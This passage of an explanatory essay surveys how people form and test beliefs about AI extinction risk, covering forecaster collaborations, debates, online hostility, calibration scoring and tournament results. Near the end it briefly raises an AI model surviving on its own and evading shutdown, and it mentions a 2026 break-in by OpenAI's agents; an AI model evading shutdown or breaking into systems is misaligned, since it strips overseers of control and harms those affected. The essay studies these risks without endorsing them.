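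This disagreement rested on different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion about AI was unlikely to settle which starting point is better, because people rely on one or the other when thinking about many subjects.

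Participants also relied on one another. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted peers suggests new evidence. Festinger would have expected people to rely on their peers in this way when nobody can test a question directly. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its view even after the evidence has changed.

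The design made participants unlikely to change their minds, so the result doesn't show that debate about AI risk is pointless. The institute picked people with firm views at the two ends of the range and left out the undecided, who would have been easier to persuade. The study also had no control group, so it can't show what the same people would have thought by June 2023 without the discussions. Modest results are common when experts argue in this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The collaboration does make one popular explanation unlikely, namely that sceptics would be worried if they had heard the arguments.

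The sceptics also said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was arguably one, though it may not meet the terms of the METR question. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would take little effort and would show whether their views have changed.

### Debates and citizens' panels

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules because they gained votes, even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

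A net change of three points could mean that hardly anybody changed their view, or that many people did, in both directions. Estimates rose at Harvard, where one speaker made the case and an interviewer questioned him. The Munk audience heard an equal case from each side and moved slightly the other way. The two events had different speakers, audiences and questions, so they don't prove that balance made the difference, but the results are what one would expect if much of a talk's effect comes from the absence of opposing replies.

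In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts and talk in moderated groups, and ask them the same questions before and after. In 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond held one over a long weekend with more than 500 American voters. Afterwards, the participants felt warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did.

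Some public deliberations have dealt with AI. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held online deliberations with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave. In 2024 a Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen residents drew up recommendations on AI for the European Union. Neither dealt mainly with whether AI might escape control.

Organisers of a deliberative poll on extinction risk from AI would have to decide how to balance opposing views. Giving equal time to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% would imply that both estimates are respectable, which is itself a view about the evidence. Organisers could reduce this problem by having each side approve the other's briefing, as in an adversarial collaboration. Measuring tolerance and understanding as well as the average estimate would also help, because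 participants might learn a good deal even if they remained as divided as they began.

### Whether there are two camps

Opinion about AI may not divide neatly into two sides. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the sources of disagreement about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released up to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's remarks about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to look for root disagreements, those that don't depend on another disagreement.

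For existential risk, they compared how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a dispute.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. This matches what the forecasters' collaboration found. It is mildly encouraging for tolerance, because it's easier to respect someone who makes a different prediction than someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives.

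The method may understate conflicts of value. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. The guests also argued mostly about what AI will do. Values matter more when people ask what to do about it, for example whether faster cures for disease would justify a 1% risk of extinction. One host chose the guests, and most of them were experts or close to it.

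Koçak and colleagues sorted conclusions into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic before comparing them, so their study can't show that people naturally fall into two groups. It does show that each side is varied, and that people who share a conclusion often share little of the reasoning behind it. The models identified 70 distinct causal stories about existential risk. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning, although there were 106 pessimistic conclusions.

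In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the stereotypes of two other camps: "Ethics", whose members care about bias, inequality and other present harms, and "Alignment", whose members care about uncontrollable AI. They accept that the groups really differ, above all in how likely each thinks uncontrollable AI is, but also in values and academic background. Even so, both groups do not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, worry about competitive pressure, and support many of the same policies.

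Combining the two divisions gives more than two positions. Emily Bender and Marc Andreessen both dismiss warnings of extinction, but she criticises the AI industry and he invests in it. A safety researcher who disagrees with both about extinction could easily side with Bender on regulation. A low estimate also doesn't always mean a lack of concern. One of the forecasting sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

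People therefore split into two camps on a yes-or-no question about extinction, but their views on AI as a whole are more varied. Bristow and colleagues argue that this variety is worth protecting because, when opinions sort into neat bundles, opponents are easier to stereotype and there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is persuasive because nobody expected it from them. Opinions were still not fully sorted by party in October 2026. Based on that month's ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, in a group with equal numbers from each party, almost four in ten of those who saw a high risk of extinction would be Republicans.

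### Hostility online

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how rude people are when they argue about AI on Reddit. They collected posts from 25 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2026. Of these subreddits, 21 exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and the other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, are for general discussion. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader would likely leave the discussion. Strong criticism of a company or a model did not count unless it was insulting.

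| Type of community | Toxic posts | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All 21 conflict communities | 30.0% | Varies by community |
| General AI communities | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Multiplying the columns shows that about 24% of posts in pro-AI communities were toxic attacks on people who oppose AI, and about 14% in anti-AI communities were toxic attacks on people who support it. This doesn't establish that AI's supporters are nastier, because one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts, and the difference in overall toxicity between the types of conflict community was not statistically significant when each subreddit counted once.

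A language model labelled the posts. Its labels were compared with those of three researchers, who had labelled 766 posts by hand with substantial but imperfect agreement. Judged against the researchers' labels, about 73% of the posts the model labelled toxic were toxic, and it caught 79% of the toxic posts. For every 100 posts it flagged, there would be about 92 toxic posts in all, so its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Errors of this size can't explain a gap between 30.0% and 4.4%, although they make the label on any single post unreliable.

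How the researchers chose the communities matters more. They picked 21 communities because these were devoted to the conflict, so a high rate there is unsurprising. They also analysed only posts with some text, and left out comments, images and anything that moderators or users had deleted. Most arguments happen in comments, and moderators presumably remove some of the worst posts, so the atmosphere may be harsher than the analysis suggests.

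These communities also argue mostly about things other than advanced AI risk, such as AI-generated art. r/AIDangers, the subreddit whose name suggests the closest interest in the danger, supplied only about 2% of the conflict posts the researchers labelled. People also argue about extinction on r/singularity, which belongs to the general group with the 4.4% rate. The study is good evidence that supporters and opponents of AI show open contempt for each other in places they go to argue, but weak evidence about how people treat each other when they disagree about extinction.

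The toxic share of posts in the conflict communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed at about that level while the number of posts grew. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025 and users shared huge numbers of images imitating the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, the number of posts more than doubled, but the toxic share hardly changed.

### From rudeness to violence

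Affective polarization is dislike of the people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with them. It need not lead to intolerance, let alone violence, so rude posts are weak evidence of how far people would go against their opponents. Someone who insults "doomers" every evening may still defend their right to march, while a courteous official may want to ban the march. A private forum that chooses its members, such as r/accelerate, is also very different from a government that forbids a protest.

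Pollsters have standard questions for most of these. To measure dislike, they ask people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), or to say how they would feel if their child married a member. To measure tolerance over AI, they could ask whether a group that wants to ban advanced AI, or one that wants to build it as fast as possible, should have the right to hold a rally in the respondent's town. The headline results from the autumn 2026 polls concern the technology, the companies and the rules. A person's fear of AI or support for a pause does not measure whether they dislike or tolerate people who disagree with them.

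Those missing answers matter more because Democrats and Republicans already dislike each other. If a view on AI comes to mark someone as a member of one party, people in the other party may dislike those who hold it. To detect this, researchers could describe a stranger who thinks AI may kill everyone, vary the stranger's party at random, and ask respondents how much they would like him. If only the stranger's party affected their answers, the hostility would not be about AI.

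Violence needs separate evidence because a few people are enough to commit it. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone once associated with Stop AI. The protest group said it was committed to non-violence. One case can't show how common support for violence is, and surveys can easily exaggerate that support. If 6% of respondents click at random on a yes-or-no question, about 3% will appear to approve of attacks on AI researchers even if nobody does. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that careless answers and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates of Americans' support for political violence. A useful survey on AI would describe a specific act, screen out inattentive respondents, and ask separately whether people approve of the act and whether they would do it themselves.

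## How well calibrated the resulting beliefs are

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. It is one test of whether the fears people pick up from news, friends and social media are proportionate to the risk. Most polls can't provide that test, because answers such as "moderate risk" or "very concerned" don't give a probability.

### How to score a forecast

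The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure of accuracy in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many forecasts.

Suppose two people forecast whether a government will order an AI company to withdraw a model next year. One says 10% and the other says 60%. If it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.36.

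Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, the second person gets the better Brier score, but the first may still be well calibrated, because events that deserve a 10% forecast happen one time in ten. Only a long series of forecasts can show calibration. If both people give the same answers about 100 such events and 10 of them happen, the first person is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.09, while the second averages 0.34 (lower is better).

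Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose a third person gives a 50% chance to 20 of those 100 events, including the 10 that happen, and 0% to the other 80. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average squared error is 0.05 because she can tell which events are more likely.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a series of outcomes, because extinction can happen only once. Anyone alive to score the forecasts lives in a world where it hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast always scores best. If the true chance of extinction this century were 50%, a person who said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 from every surviving judge, while a person who said 0% would get a perfect score of 0. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes a related argument that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback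 is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They can check how well the same people did on shorter-term questions, whether their answers are consistent with one another, and how closely they agree with experts.

### A tournament on the end of the world

The largest attempt at the first test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which led to the adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win money for explanations that teammates found useful. Nobody could score the long-run forecasts, so the institute also paid participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

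The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups were proportionally much closer on a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, with a median of 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts.

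The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimate, which was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion, since the experts may have been reacting to news that more people were working on AI safety. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

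The experts in the tournament may not be typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

### How the tournament's nearer forecasts turned out

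By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
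| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Scored as a simple yes-or-no forecast, the Olympiad result would give the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The errors on the four results are related, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to miss all of them.

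The experts' greater accuracy on AI also doesn't prove that they understood technology better. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for clean energy.

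Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, a gap comparable to that between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. This is the clearest evidence that the public forecasts these subjects less accurately than specialists or practised forecasters.

Even so, a rule that predicted no change beat the typical participant, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A good score therefore has limited meaning, because someone who dismisses every danger will do well in any quiet period, including one just before a disaster.

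Short-run accuracy in the tournament did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, though the designers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk. One reason may be that people who disagreed about extinction had mostly agreed about the next two years. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from the start of an exponential curve, which looks similar.

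Karger and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that people may look harder for evidence that suits them when no result will soon show whether they were right. The participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The institute found that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but predicting what one's peers think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

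### The panel that followed

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

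In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did on every AI measure in the table. The three-year difference in LEAP is in the opposite direction, though the two panels had different members and questions.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive. For nearer outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts therefore seem to have repeated their earlier underestimation, even after seeing how those forecasts turned out. Researchers should check the public's forecasts in the same way, question by question, before assuming that the ranking from the tournament still holds.

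Even a near-term question can be hard to settle. The spring survey asked how METR's time horizons would develop. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level.

An earlier LEAP survey asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters, and people already disagree about the answer. The institute later announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the models keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is sound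 because nobody knows how the superforecasters would do on today's questions.

### Whether people's answers fit together

Checking whether a person's estimates of extinction risk are consistent with each other can reveal errors without waiting for the outcome. If someone thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction by 2050 than by 2100, at least one of those estimates must be wrong, because extinction by 2050 would also count as extinction by 2100.

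The public's estimates of extinction risk from AI fail one such test badly. In the institute's survey, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when people answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage and had also seen the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Estimates of extinction from any cause had also dropped sharply with the switch to "1 in X". With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% risk implies an expected toll of some 160 million deaths, while 1 in 30 million implies about 270.

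The second figure is not a reliable measure of the public's real opinion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number on offer. They may have meant only "very unlikely". The exercise also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating their effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others more common events as odds. No one seems to have asked the tournament's participants in the "1 in X" format, so it is unclear how much of the experts' 3% depends on the percentage scale.

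The words people use to describe their views on AI risk can also be misleading. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%. Many people who call themselves worried give a lower number.

Specialists are inconsistent too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. Another randomly chosen group answered a narrower question that counted only cases where humans had failed to control AI. Their median was 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey's combined forecast also gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the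 second date should be no later than the first.

The answers a survey offers can also misrepresent what people believe. A LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, even the slow scenario was close to AGI. If so, a person who expected much less progress had no suitable answer and would probably have chosen "slow".

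The effect of question order is less clear. Dreksler and colleagues list it among the problems to keep in mind when reading surveys about AI, but when YouGov varied what respondents saw beforehand in a 2023 test, their concern about extinction barely changed. A pollster could test order directly by asking half of a sample about nuclear war first and the other half about AI first. People who have just imagined one catastrophe might find the next easier to believe, or might think it mild in comparison.

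Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This could be reasonable, because AI might help someone build a weapon. But a person's estimate for AI could also partly reflect how fragile they think the world is in general.

### Whether estimates fit priorities

Beliefs about AI risk can also be checked against people's priorities. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 averages about 0.07% a year. An American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident is about 0.012%, so an American who really believes the 5% figure thinks AI is about six times as likely to kill her in an average year as a road accident is. Yet in Jain's poll, most voters who said AI was likely to cause human extinction did not include AI in their top two issues.

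A voter can consistently believe that advanced AI poses a serious risk and still rank it low among her priorities. She can do very little about it on her own, unlike a driver who can reduce her risk by wearing a seat belt. She may also think that most of the danger is decades away, or that no candidate would reduce it. Her priorities would be clearer evidence against her stated estimate if she thought a policy would work and required no sacrifice from her, but still didn't think it mattered.

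The tournament's participants did better on this test. The institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' choice was consistent with their forecasts, because their median probability of extinction from AI, though below 1%, was about five times their median for nuclear war.

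### How far the public differs from experts

Experts are generally more optimistic about AI than the public is. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups agreed fairly well on medical diagnosis and criminal use, but disagreed more about letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

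The public isn't clearly more pessimistic about extinction, however. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median of 2%, which was between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, and below the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People can expect AI to make ordinary life worse without expecting it to kill everyone, and a researcher can be enthusiastic about AI's effect on ordinary life while still seeing a risk of extinction.

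These comparisons don't show that the public is wrong wherever it differs from experts, partly because experts disagree too much to provide a standard. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while many others put the chance near zero. Plenty of experts would therefore agree with a layperson who says 1%, and plenty with one who says 20%.

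Expert opinion also changes quickly. In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. Someone who said 2047 in 2022 would have been 13 years ahead of the expert forecast, then matched it a year later without changing her mind. Since experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, members of the public who expect faster change than experts do may be better calibrated on that point.

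Expertise also has limits here. A person who trains language models knows how they work, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments would react, how wars start and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. Superforecasters may know more about some of these, but their reputation rests mostly on forecasts of events within a year or two, and it is uncertain how well their skill transfers to forecasts about the end of the century.

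Karger suggests that policymakers handle this disagreement by checking whether their decision changes when they use the superforecasters' figure instead of the experts'. If a safety rule is justified at both 0.3% and 3%, they can adopt it without settling who is right. If the decision depends on the figure, they should be less confident in either choice.

### Whether news, community or discussion helps

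The surveys of news use by Brewer and colleagues and by Reuters/Ipsos can't show whether people who follow AI closely forecast it better, because neither collected probabilities for events whose outcomes are now known. A heavy reader might know more facts and still be too confident in them.

The evidence on community membership is only suggestive. In the tournament, the group with far more effective altruists assigned a higher probability to the AI progress that occurred, but it also contained more AI specialists, who might have done so anyway. The institute asked who had attended a meetup, so it could compare attendees with others in their field. The AI Futures Project, which comes out of the safety communities, expects rapid progress and moved its dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its members had less to correct than the typical expert, but the small revision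 doesn't show that their forecast is accurate.

There is better evidence that discussion helps, though on subjects other than AI catastrophe. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that working in teams somewhat improved accuracy in US government-funded forecasting tournaments on world politics. But the organisers had trained participants in probability and urged them to look for opposing views, which friends in a group chat rarely do. In the XPT, the median of many forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, but that gain came from combining people's answers and doesn't show that discussion improved anyone's judgement.

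A record of good forecasts is a more dependable sign than any of these. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading AI models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, but did significantly worse than forecasters with a strong record there. Such forecasters can be very well calibrated. In one three-year political tournament, thousands of participants were only about 3% overconfident on average. But their questions resolved within months, so they could learn from their mistakes, which no one has yet been able to do with forecasts of extinction.

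### Being right about speed and being right about danger

The safety communities were right about the speed of AI progress, but that is weaker evidence that they are right about catastrophe. Some arithmetic shows how much weaker. If a catastrophe requires AGI, then

chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance of AGI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, would put the overall risk at 4%. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the chance of arrival would become 100% and her estimate would rise to 5%. Even if she had expected AGI much later, her estimate would change by only one percentage point.

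The same reasoning limits how much the superforecasters' errors about AI progress count against their 0.38% estimate. Even if they had underestimated the chance of AGI by half, correcting that error would only double their estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The remaining difference concerns what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

Speed can still affect the second factor. If AGI comes in 2030 instead of 2080, researchers have 50 fewer years to learn how to control it, and governments have less time to agree on rules. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on preparation should therefore raise her estimate by more than a quarter when progress is faster than she expected, though she has less reason to if she thinks AI systems will be easy to correct as problems appear.

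Forecasts about dangerous behaviour would test beliefs about danger more directly than benchmark scores do. One of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar body would find that a model could survive on its own and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it happens, they will have been wrong about something much closer to the dispute than a mathematics medal, though their new estimate would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.
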